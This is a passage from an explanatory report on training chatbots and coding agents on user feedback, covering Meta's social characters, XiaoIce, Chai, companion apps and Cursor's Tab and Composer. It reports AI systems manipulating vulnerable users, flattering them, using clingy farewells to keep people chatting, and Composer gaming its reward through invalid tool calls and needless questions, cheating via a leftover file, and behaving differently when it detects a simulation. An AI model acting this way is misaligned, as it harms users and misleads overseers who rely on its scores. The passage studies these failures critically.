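Vetoes might work better if the developer also supplied good replies for the chatbot to copy. Xu and colleagues did this with BlenderBot by replacing unsafe replies with offers to change the subject. For bookings, a program could check whether the tool had failed and reward the chatbot for saying so. Williams and colleagues did not test either approach. The second would be much harder to apply to personal advice, because no program can check whether a reply was honest and wise.

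### Limits of the simulation

The experiment shows that training a model for approval can teach it to manipulate people. It can't show how often this happens in real products, because the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble and the simulated raters followed instructions about what to like. Real booking tools usually work, and people who take dangerous advice often regret it.

Williams and colleagues argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real people give similar feedback. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users gave above-average ratings to potentially harmful conversations, which makes that assumption plausible. For the results to matter, though, the chatbot must also be able to identify those people, and the gain must outweigh every other reward.

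In a commercial system, other rewards could outweigh the reward for manipulation. In the invented example, manipulation gains three points from a vulnerable user, so a separate safety reward that reliably subtracted more than three would make honesty the better strategy. The safety data in the experiment taught good behaviour in other conversations but left the reward for manipulation unchanged. A safety reward would have to detect the manipulation, which the veto model often failed to do.

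The models were also small by the standards of 2026. Williams and colleagues found the same rise in harmful behaviour in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion weights, so it was not limited to Llama. They expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective. They tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, but the training was too unstable to test this, and it produced no more harmful behaviour than training on one or two turns.

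The researchers say they do not advocate training on user feedback. They note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to take harmful actions had occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on such feedback. A handful of cases isn't enough to show that the training caused this behavior, particularly as those platforms also attract people who want emotional support.

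### Later evidence from newer models and real people

The closest follow-up is *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), which again trained models on ratings from gameable users in therapy, advice and political settings. It found that safety training can reduce or increase the harm that emerges, depending on how the setting is designed. The earlier remedies also had mixed results.

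The follow-up also examined what the simulated users rewarded. Those who wanted encouragement gave lower ratings to replies that hedged or deflected and higher ratings to replies that asked questions. In the political setting, agreement with the user's beliefs mattered most, but a structured format also helped. A model therefore partly learns the simulated user's taste in style, which real people may not share.

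Studies of real people support parts of the argument. Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead paid raters about factual and coding questions. However, the stakes were lower than in the therapy setting, and the models had no personal details to exploit.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a chatbot partly to earn "Love" reactions, which real users had often given to affectionate farewells. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with moderate training and to 2.8% with aggressive training, which sometimes made the chatbot say goodbye repeatedly. This was a mild form of reward hacking. The researchers limited it by trying different weights for each reward, and they largely preserved safety and helpfulness by rewarding those too. Nie and colleagues at Meta were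 more cautious and did not use predicted user reactions as a direct reward.

These results all show that training exploits weaknesses in feedback, but they aren't evidence that a commercial chatbot has learned to single out vulnerable users. They don't rule it out either, because an overall figure, such as the share of responses containing "bye", can't show how a model treats 2% of people. Repeating the full experiment with real users would be hard to justify, because it would mean repeatedly releasing a chatbot that might encourage them to harm themselves.

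*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) instead tested existing assistants for manipulation aimed at vulnerable customers. Across five conditions, GPT-6.1 Sol pushed customers in at most 2.1% of cases, while the rate for Gemini 3 Flash ranged from 16% to 95%. Larger models were not reliably safer. The 32-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 pushed customers more often than the 7-billion-weight version in three of the five conditions. The study measured how finished models behave, so it doesn't show whether training on users' approval caused the differences. But GPT-6.1 Sol's low rate shows that a capable recent model need not push customers often.

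## Meta's social chatbots, 2024 to 2025: rewarding continued use

Most users never rate a reply, but a company can record whether each user sends another message and whether they return the next day. Between August 2024 and March 2025, Meta released eight versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and judged them mainly by how much people used them. Its engineers concluded that a model could too easily exploit signals of continued use if they were direct rewards, so they relied mostly on paid annotators. Most of the new versions increased use, but Meta's published results don't show whether people were better off as a result.

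### Counting turns: XiaoIce and Chai

Microsoft had made engagement the goal of its Chinese chatbot XiaoIce ten years earlier. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) measured success in conversation turns per session, the average number of exchanges between user and chatbot in one sitting. The first XiaoIce, in 2014, averaged 5, and the average from 2016 onwards was 23. Conversations between people averaged 9 in Microsoft's user study.

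A chatbot can inflate this figure by replying "I don't understand, what do you mean?", because the user then has to write again. Zhou and colleagues expected such tricks to fail in the long run, since bored users leave, so they averaged the figure over one to six months. They also added features that shorten conversations, such as controlling household devices, hoping that a useful chatbot would keep its users. An average over active users can also rise when people who dislike the chatbot give up. Microsoft also counted active users, who reached 660 million by 2018, so departures probably don't explain the rise in XiaoIce's average.

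The longest conversation Microsoft found in its logs lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and had 7,151 turns. The company limited each session to 30 minutes to make people take breaks, although this worked against the measure Zhou and colleagues were trying to raise. They worried that users might become addicted to a personality no human could match, and asked whether a user who was cutting herself off from other people should stay in control of the conversation.

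XiaoIce's designers used the measure mostly to guide their own trial and error. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used predicted engagement to choose each reply on Chai, an app where people chat with characters. They trained a small reward model on millions of past exchanges to predict whether the user would keep writing. The chatbot drafted four replies to each message, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest. The chatbot's weights did not change.

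The reward model learned to treat the last replies in every conversation as failures, because the user stopped soon after them. This rule is crude because it ignores whether the user left satisfied. If someone asks whether to put all their savings into a friend's company, gets sound advice and happily closes the app, the advice counts as a failure.

Irvine and colleagues also tried a different target, whether the user would accept a reply or press a button to get another. They tested each version of the reward model on a separate group of new users for thirty days and compared the results with those from the same chatbot without a reward model.

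| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The target that lengthened conversations the most increased retention the least. That difference is probably real, since the margins of error on the retention figures are about 4.5 points. According to the paper's summary, making conversations up to 70% longer "translates to" over 30% more retention, but conversations grew by only 16.8% in the test that produced the retention figure. These are relative changes, so if 10 in 100 users would otherwise have been active on day 30, about 13 were.

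Star ratings were less useful. 84% of them were the maximum of four stars, and a reward model that predicted whether a user would give four stars had no clear effect on conversation length. One that predicted whether a user would give at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%. As with BlenderBot, users' complaints seem to have been more informative than their praise. Delaying each reply by a second shortened conversations by 3%, so conversation length also depended on factors other than what the chatbot wrote.

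### How Meta built each version

Nie and colleagues compare Meta's work to climbing a mountain of unknown shape, where height stands for engagement. Engineers can't calculate how a small change to a model's weights will affect how often people open Instagram, so they use reward models to estimate which changes will increase engagement, update the model accordingly and test the result on real users. Meta produced fifteen versions this way, all based on its Llama 3.1 model. It developed the first seven before the public launch in July 2024.

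Each cycle began with recent conversations. Software removed private and unsafe material, thinned out near-duplicates and limited any one character to 3% of the sample so that popular characters would not dominate. Annotators then read a conversation and chose the more engaging of two possible replies. They also marked needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor replies. A preference model learned to predict their choices. Other models learned to predict users' actions, such as continuing the conversation within ten minutes, pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down, sending a heart or writing a complaint.

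Meta made training examples through rejection sampling. Several candidate models wrote replies to real conversations, the reward model picked the best reply to each, and the chatbot learned to reproduce that reply if its score passed a threshold. Reinforcement learning then raised the chatbot's scores from the preference model. Reinforcement learning worked much better on conversations with the latest version than on older conversations, producing 10.6% more engagement depth (a measure explained below) in Meta's comparison.

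The whole programme aimed for engagement but rewarded it only indirectly. The chatbot learned mainly from annotators' opinions about what is engaging. Meta also used people's behaviour to predict whether they would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up, and these predictions helped select the examples the chatbot copied. It then used their behaviour to judge whether a new version had succeeded.

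### Breadth and depth

For each new version, Meta ran a week-long A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic on the new model and 10% on the old one. It calculated two measures for each group:

$$\text{breadth}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}Y_{i,d}\right),\qquad \text{depth}=\frac{\sum_{i} S_i}{\sum_{i} A_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of users in the group and $D$ is the number of periods, such as days, in the test. $Y_{i,d}$ is 1 if user $i$ engaged in period $d$ and 0 otherwise, so breadth is the average share of periods in which people used the chatbot. $S_i$ is a user's total engagement over the week, such as the number of messages sent, and $A_i$ is 1 if that total is above zero, so depth is the average total engagement among people who used the chatbot at all.

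Depth alone can be misleading. Suppose that, in a group of ten people over seven days, two people chat on six days each and send 95 messages each, two chat on one day each and send five messages each, and six never chat. Breadth is 14 active days out of a possible 70, or 20%, and depth is 200 messages divided by four people, or 50. If a new version drives away the two light users and changes nothing else, breadth falls to 17% but depth rises to 95.

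The table shows the results for the eight released versions. The last two columns give how often the reward model rated the new version's reply above the old one's, on conversations with the public and on internal conversations with staff and hired testers.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Preferred, user traffic | Preferred, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
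| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions improved both measures. Their detailed results show only six, because version 8's breadth fell, though by too little to distinguish from chance. Four versions (10, 11, 13 and 14) made gains on both measures that chance is unlikely to explain. That is still a strong record for a product with millions of users.

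Better conversation accounts for only part of the gains. Version 9 could draw pictures on request, and Nie and colleagues credit that feature with a 1.7% gain in breadth, about equal to the version's total gain. The focus on social chat also weakened programming ability. Version 7 solved 66.6% of a standard set of short programming problems, while the Llama model it came from solved 86.0%.

### The failure of version 12

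Version 12 scored higher on user traffic than any other release, but it was the only one to reduce depth, and breadth did not change. On internal traffic, the reward model scored the previous version higher. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning the chatbot had learned the reward model's quirks on the kind of conversation used in training and had stopped getting better at engaging people.

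A simple calculation shows why a very high preference rate is suspicious. Suppose the reward model judges a pair of replies correctly with probability $a$, and the new version is truly better in a share $w$ of conversations. If the reward model's mistakes favour neither version, it will prefer the new one at the rate

$$p = w\,a+(1-w)(1-a)$$

Meta's best preference model agreed with annotators on about 75% of pairs from recorded conversations. If accuracy $a$ is 75%, a preference rate of 60% means the new version is better in 70% of conversations, and a rate of 70.7% means it is better in 91%. An improvement that large should have shown up in the A/B test. On live chats with annotators, agreement was only 65%. At that accuracy, even a version that was better every time would win 65% of comparisons. A higher rate suggests that the mistakes favour the new version, as tends to happen when training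 against a flawed reward model. The limit is looser than these figures imply, because annotators often disagree with each other and some of the reward model's apparent mistakes may be the annotators'.

Reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on annotations up to 18 November 2024, a week before version 12's release, agreed with annotators on 63% of live comparisons from its newest batch of data. On the next batch, six weeks later, agreement fell to 55%, when guessing would give 50%. A chatbot that changes a lot in one step starts having conversations unlike those in its reward model's training data.

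After version 12 failed, Meta decided to keep the preference rate below 65% and aim for about 60%. It also began to treat a large gap between the rates on user and internal traffic as a warning. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to these limits, but version 14 scored 68.1% on user traffic and had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 had also exceeded 65% and done well, so the evidence for that exact ceiling is weak. The gap distinguishes version 12 more clearly, since it was 27 points for that version and no more than 11 for any other, but many other rules would also fit a single failure.

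### Four biases in what users signal

Nie and colleagues found four biases that made predicted thumbs-ups and predicted continued conversations unsafe as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, though using them might seem simpler than relying on annotators. In a small study, both predictions agreed well with the preference model. They also trended upwards from version 7 to version 12, the version that failed.

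Users seldom press thumbs-up when the chatbot asks what they mean, even if the question leads to a better answer. They save the rating for the final answer, so a chatbot trained on these ratings would learn to write long answers instead of asking. Users also tend to press the button at the end of a conversation, during the thanks and good wishes, so the predictor attributes the thumbs-up to the pleasantries. Nie and colleagues see this as the same problem that made ChatGPT flatter people in April 2025.

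The other two biases come from the conversation around the reply. Some uses, such as romantic role-play and requests for images, differ greatly in the proportion of positive signals they attract. A predictor can therefore score well by recognising the type of conversation without judging the reply. A chatbot rewarded by such a predictor might learn to steer people towards whichever type scores highest. The predictors also relied too much on the user's mood in earlier messages. Somebody who has enjoyed a chat for half an hour will probably carry on after a dull reply, and the dull reply gets credit for that.

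Meta still used both predictions as extra scores in rejection sampling. This is less risky than using them in reinforcement learning, because the chatbot learns to imitate the best of a few replies that existing models would write anyway. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the chatbot for as long as the score rises, which creates far more opportunity to find replies that score well but that people don't like.

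### Training for hearts

Another team at Meta did put a predicted reaction into the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes work on the Meta AI assistant, where users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets one. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs because hearts were most strongly linked to continued use. When the share of hearts a new user gave on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

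The heart predictor worked very well as a gauge. Across ten earlier models, none trained on hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that users actually gave. The team then added it to the rewards for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% |
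| 0.3 | +28% | −16% |

Hearts rose from about 100 per 100,000 replies to 110 and 128, with the largest increases in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The helpfulness score fell considerably in exchange for this small gain, although the score came from a reward model and users may not have noticed the full difference.

This chatbot learned to say goodbye too often because replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received a heart in the training data. Both new models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. Nie and colleagues had feared that thumbs-up ratings would encourage these same habits. The predictor also gave low scores to proper refusals, because people seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request. Filtering the data hardly helped, so the team relied on the safety reward to counteract the problem.

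A chatbot rewarded for hearts ends conversations warmly, while one rewarded for getting another message is trained towards prolonging them. Yet users who give more hearts are also more likely to come back. This may be because people who like the assistant do both, in which case training for hearts would not make users more likely to return.

### Does more use mean more benefit?

People generally return to things that help them or that they enjoy, so use is some evidence of benefit. For lonely people the benefit may be substantial. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) argues for the claim in its title and proposes that companions work by making people feel heard. As part of the research, people talked to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day for a week.

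Effects measured over a week may not last. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared an AI that sought a relationship with the user with one that avoided it. The relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood by about 2.5 percentage points, but the improvement shrank from session to session, and a month of use did not improve wellbeing. People stayed attached to the AI even as they found it less appealing. A company that measured only use would have counted that attachment as success.

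OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the largest trial of ChatGPT itself. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to it for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people, depended more on the chatbot emotionally and reported more compulsive use, even after the researchers adjusted for starting scores. The link was strongest for emotional dependence.

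The trial does not show that the extra time caused these problems. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice, and to personal, impersonal or open topics, but participants decided how long to talk. Someone who had a bad month might have become lonelier and so turned to ChatGPT more. Average loneliness fell slightly during the trial, but every group used a chatbot, so the season could have caused the drop.

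In the randomized part of the trial, however, the design that people used most was not clearly the worst for them. People given an expressive, emotionally engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those given text. At equal amounts of use, the voice group was less lonely and less dependent than the text group. But comparing people at equal use leaves out any harm done by the additional minutes, and the advantages of voice faded among heavy users.

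Surveys of companion users also suggest more specific risks than time spent. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. The two were linked indirectly through problematic use, such as use that people struggle to control. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing through less contact with other people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, and the study's statistical correction can't fully make up for the missing answers.

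Some of what a company counts as engagement is plainly unwanted by users. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o play a user who chats briefly with a companion app and then says goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. On the five commercial apps, 37.4% of the replies were attempts to keep the user from leaving, such as complaining that it was too soon, hinting at a secret or claiming to need the user. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, made no such attempts.

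In an experiment with 1,161 adults, people talked to a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a polite farewell or one of these tactics. After a polite farewell, they sent another 0.23 messages on average and stayed for another 16 seconds. When the chatbot wrote "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. "No, you're not going" produced 1.6 messages. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of people who wrote back, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Their messages would still count as gains under Meta's measure of depth or XiaoIce's turns per session.

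The audit is weak evidence that training for engagement taught the apps to use these tactics. Chai had published its method of selecting replies that keep people writing, yet it had the lowest rate of the five, though the app may have changed its method since 2023 and its characters differ from those on other apps. Chatbots could also pick up clingy farewells from fiction, or from instructions to play a devoted partner. De Freitas and colleagues found that the tactics can also drive users away, because people who felt manipulated were more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others. A measure taken over months might therefore discourage the worst tactics, as Zhou and colleagues hoped.

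### What Meta and OpenAI chose to measure

In August 2025, three months after withdrawing its flattering update, OpenAI published a different goal in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company wrote that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". It added that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, a gentler measure than XiaoIce's 30-minute limit.

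Meta reports depth as a main indicator of success, while OpenAI rejects something like depth as a goal. But OpenAI also says that it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. This measure is close to Meta's breadth, so the two companies differ less than they first appear to. It also rose in the A/B test of the flattering update, so it had already misled OpenAI once. OpenAI's statement describes what the company values but gives no formula or weights, so outsiders can't check how much a finished task counts compared with a returning user.

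The two products also serve different purposes. A person who wants help with a lab result has a task that can end, while someone who chats with a character for fun may want the conversation itself and may be glad if it runs longer. Use is therefore a more reasonable proxy for value to the user in entertainment than in advice, provided that people would still choose to spend the time, looking back.

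Meta describes its characters as serving "entertainment, social connections and well-being". Nie and colleagues report engagement, safety procedures, needless refusals, adherence to a character's description and the tone of replies. They report no results for loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence, compulsive use, sleep or regret. They also give only averages for engagement, which could hide differences that matter greatly for people's welfare. A 19.4% rise in depth could mean that everybody wrote about a fifth more. If users had been sending 50 messages a week, it could also mean that 2% of them went up to 535 and the rest did not change.

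Meta could have collected some of this information in the tests it was already running. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, loneliness scores had a standard deviation of 0.77 on a four-point scale. With that much variation, answers from about 3,700 users on each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 points. A week is probably too short for such a difference to develop, so Meta would need to leave some users on the older model for several months. It would also have to survey people who had stopped using the characters, since they may have left because the chatbot was harming them or because they no longer needed it.

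## Cursor, 2025 to 2026: rewarding work that users keep

Meta could measure how much people chatted with its characters, but not what they gained from it. Programmers leave clearer evidence of what helps them, because they keep code that suits them and delete or rewrite the rest. The company behind Cursor, a program for writing software, trains two AI models on what users do with their output. Tab suggests the next small change, and Composer carries out whole requests. Both improved by the company's own measures, but Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work.

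SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). The product became Grok Build on 30 November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). The performance figures for Tab and Composer come from the company, which gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

### When a suggestion is worth showing

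Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million times a day in total. It predicts the programmer's next change and can display it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Tab also has to learn when to show nothing, because wrong suggestions break people's concentration and sometimes even a perfect model could not predict what the programmer will do next.

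In 2022, the rival assistant GitHub Copilot used a separate filter for this. It calculated a score from 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor built the decision into Tab's own training instead, as described by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

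$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

This is positive when $p$ is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward shows a suggestion only above that point. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. In general, if the reward is $a$ for acceptance and $-b$ for rejection, the average reward for showing a suggestion is positive when $p$ exceeds $b/(a+b)$. A company that worried more about interruptions could set both $a$ and $b$ to 0.5, which would raise the threshold to 50%. The reward Cursor uses is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

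The training method requires user reactions to the current model's suggestions, because reactions to an older version don't show how the new one performs. Cursor therefore releases a new version and collects data for the next training step every one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore rose by only about 1% for the same amount of use (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and almost all the benefit came from removing unwelcome suggestions. For example, if programmers used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. That is a substantial relief for someone trying to concentrate, but it isn't evidence that Tab predicts many more changes correctly.

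Copilot's developers have since taken a different approach. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model that receives a reward of 1 if its response passes validation checks and 0 otherwise. About a fifth of the 65,914 examples in its data contain no edit, including 5,705 in which no edit was wanted. This method doesn't rely on users' hasty reactions, but the developers have to judge in advance when a programmer would not want an edit.

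### A new Composer every five hours

Composer is an agent, a model that completes a request through a series of actions, such as reading files, editing code and running commands. It is trained mostly on simulated tasks. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the reward on these tasks depends on whether the code is correct, concise and well engineered.

Cursor adds training on live use because a programmer is much harder to simulate than a computer. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says that Composer also sometimes behaves differently when it detects a simulation. But live use can't replace simulated tasks, because Cursor can run a simulated task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts, while a user normally sees only one. Cassano also says that people would abandon a bad model and give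 it no feedback, so live training can only improve a model that is already good.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described the cycle in March 2026. Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of words and word fragments from users' sessions, and converts users' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts the model's weights and runs regression tests to check that the new version has not become worse at things the old one did well. These tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks from the company's own engineers. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

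Cursor hurries for a technical reason, as it does with Tab. Training on reactions to older versions would make a habit more likely to grow past the point where it helps. This problem is related to the overfitting that spoiled one of Meta's releases.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups and waited 10.3% less time for replies. Cursor doesn't give the starting rates. If users had been keeping 80% of edits and the increase is relative, they would now keep about 82%. Faster replies may also have pleased users even if the code was no better. Cassano said Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" with the output, but he declined to describe the reward used for Composer 2's main training.

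### Two ways to avoid a bad score

The first reward hack involved tool calls, the commands Composer writes to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose that success scores 1 and failure scores −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a proper attempt scores −0.6 on average. An invalid call avoids this penalty because Cursor discards the example.

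A discarded example can't directly teach a model anything, so the habit probably grew through the examples that remained. Training on each failed attempt made the actions in it less likely. Since the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one, other actions became more likely, including invalid calls, and no example made those calls less likely again. Cursor describes the invalid calls as deliberate, but this process doesn't require the model to plan.

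The company fixed the fault by keeping the invalid calls in the data as negative examples. In the invented numbers, such a call now scores −1, so even a poor attempt at the task scores higher. This fix works less well on longer tasks, because one bad call among hundreds hardly affects the final reward. For a later version, described in Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point of the mistake. It then trains the model to act without the hint as it would with it.

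In the second, less obvious hack, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it could avoid the lower score a risky edit might bring by asking a question and writing no code. Some of those questions were presumably useful, since Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous.

Tab can also avoid a penalty by doing nothing, yet it keeps making suggestions because good ones earn points. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer's incentive to ask questions instead of editing never reversed because of a quirk in the reward, which they do not explain. A reward would have this effect if it gave zero for an edit the user keeps, −1 for an edit the user rejects and zero for a question. An edit with a 90% chance of success would then score −0.1 on average, so asking a question would still score higher.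 A model trained on this reward would eventually stop editing almost entirely.

Cursor noticed the problem because it was monitoring how often Composer edited code and saw the rate falling. It changed the reward until the rate stabilised, but has not published the change. In the invented example, a reward of 0.5 for a kept edit would make editing worthwhile whenever the chance of success exceeded two thirds.

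This hack would not have lowered the share of edits that users keep, and might have raised it. Suppose Composer receives 60 easy requests, on which users keep 95% of its edits, and 40 hard ones, on which they keep 50%. If it edits every time, users keep 77 edits out of 100. If it asks a question instead of editing on half the hard requests, they keep 67 out of 80. The share rises from 77% to 84%, although Composer has done less of the work users asked for. Cursor doesn't report an editing rate with its A/B results, so outsiders can't tell whether avoiding hard edits contributed to the 2.28%.

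Cursor also tests how Composer handles ambiguous requests and whether it leaves code unchanged when a user only asks a question. A model that never edited anything would pass the second test, so Cursor needs a test for excessive caution too.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training creates more opportunities for reward hacking, because a model can exploit a fault at any stage between recording users' behaviour and calculating the reward. But they argue that cheating is harder to sustain than in a simulation, where it just earns the model a higher score. People trying to get work done will object, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

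Cursor's two examples only partly support this argument. Programmers could see that a tool call had failed or that Composer had asked a needless question, but the reward ignored the failed call and did not penalise Composer for the edit it hadn't made. Users' annoyance can correct a model only if the reward reflects it. Cursor's monitoring caught the second hack, and the company doesn't say how it found the first.

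Monitoring can expose cheating in simulations too. In one simulated task, Composer 2.5 had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a program. It used a leftover file to work out how the missing code had been defined. Cursor's automated monitors caught this without a user complaint. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, reports that on three sets of programming tasks, better screening of the training tasks and monitoring of the model's behaviour cut the rate of solutions obtained by cheating from 28.57% to 0.56%.

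The Qwen team considers users the most faithful judges, because they know what they wanted. It also warns that every measure is a proxy and that training widens the gap between the proxy and what people want. For code, much of that gap consists of faults nobody has noticed yet.

Composer receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If the code does not run, the programmer will usually discover that within the hour. But an error that occurs only in rare cases may go unnoticed until a customer encounters it weeks later, and a security hole may go unnoticed until somebody attacks the program. Until then, the faulty code counts as work the user kept.

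Suppose that after an hour, users have kept 90% of quick solutions but only 85% of careful ones, which take longer to read. Over the next six months, 10% of the quick solutions cause a serious fault, compared with 2% of the careful ones. A reward based on what users keep after an hour favours the quick solutions, although most programmers would choose the careful ones if they knew about the faults.

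Waiting longer before scoring the code would help. Cursor also measures a "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's code that remains after fixed intervals. But a company that releases a new version every five hours could release 144 versions before a fault that takes 30 days to appear affected any score. Longer waits also add errors, because people delete good code when a project changes direction and keep confusing code that they are afraid to change.

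Waiting longer to measure users' reactions doesn't help if the harm falls on someone else. Customers whose data leaks through a security hole may never have heard of Cursor, and the programmer who accepted the code may have changed jobs. The reward reflects their losses only if the developer accounts for them, for instance with a security check that can reject an edit the user likes. Cursor's simulated training and its tests of code quality may catch some of these faults, but its users' reactions will often not reveal them.

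### What five hours leaves out

Fast releases expose customers to mistakes. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which helps run Cursor's training, points out in the Sequoia Capital interview that a failed simulation wastes only computing time, while a strange answer in live use gives a person a bad experience. The regression tests reduce this risk but can catch only the faults they measure.

As with updates to ChatGPT, small changes could also add up even if each version passes a comparison with the last. At one release every five hours, Cursor could release 33 versions in a week. If each edited code 0.5% less often than the one before, the rate of edits would fall by about 15% over the week. Frequent releases also let Cursor fix a fault within hours of finding it.

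Cursor expects the cycle to slow down as Composer takes on longer tasks. Users might then return only every few hours and would judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Jackson and colleagues expect the feedback to be rarer but clearer. This feedback would still come before most security holes or maintenance problems appeared.

The company is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Training on feedback from a team that reviews code carefully could make its version more careful. This would work less well for a team that accepts whatever the model writes, although that team might need careful code most.

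### Conversations that leave nothing to keep

Cursor's method suits work that users can test, change and discard. A chatbot that drafts letters or builds spreadsheets could learn in a similar way, although keeping a draft is weaker evidence than keeping code that runs. For example, some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it.

Personal advice is harder still, because the developer has no file to check. If someone asks whether to put all their savings into a friend's company, the developer could ask later whether they followed the advice, but people also follow bad advice. If an encouraging reply persuades them to invest, they have "kept" it in the only sense available. The chatbot can therefore raise its score by being more persuasive, whereas a program that crashes gives the programmer evidence of failure however persuasive the model is.

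Composer's second hack could carry over to chatbots more easily than its successes. If a chatbot answers every hard question with another question, it gives no advice for users to reject. Penalising all questions would be a poor remedy, because a good adviser would ask how large the savings are before answering.

Data from Cursor's users has already been used to train a more general model. Cursor and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 in July 2026 for work that includes finance and law, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the model was trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data. The company presents this data as examples of how developers and agents work, and does not say that it rewarded Grok for work people kept. A company could track whether clients keep the documents their lawyers produce, but a client may keep a badly drafted contract for years and discover the fault only in a dispute.

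## Learning from what users write in reply

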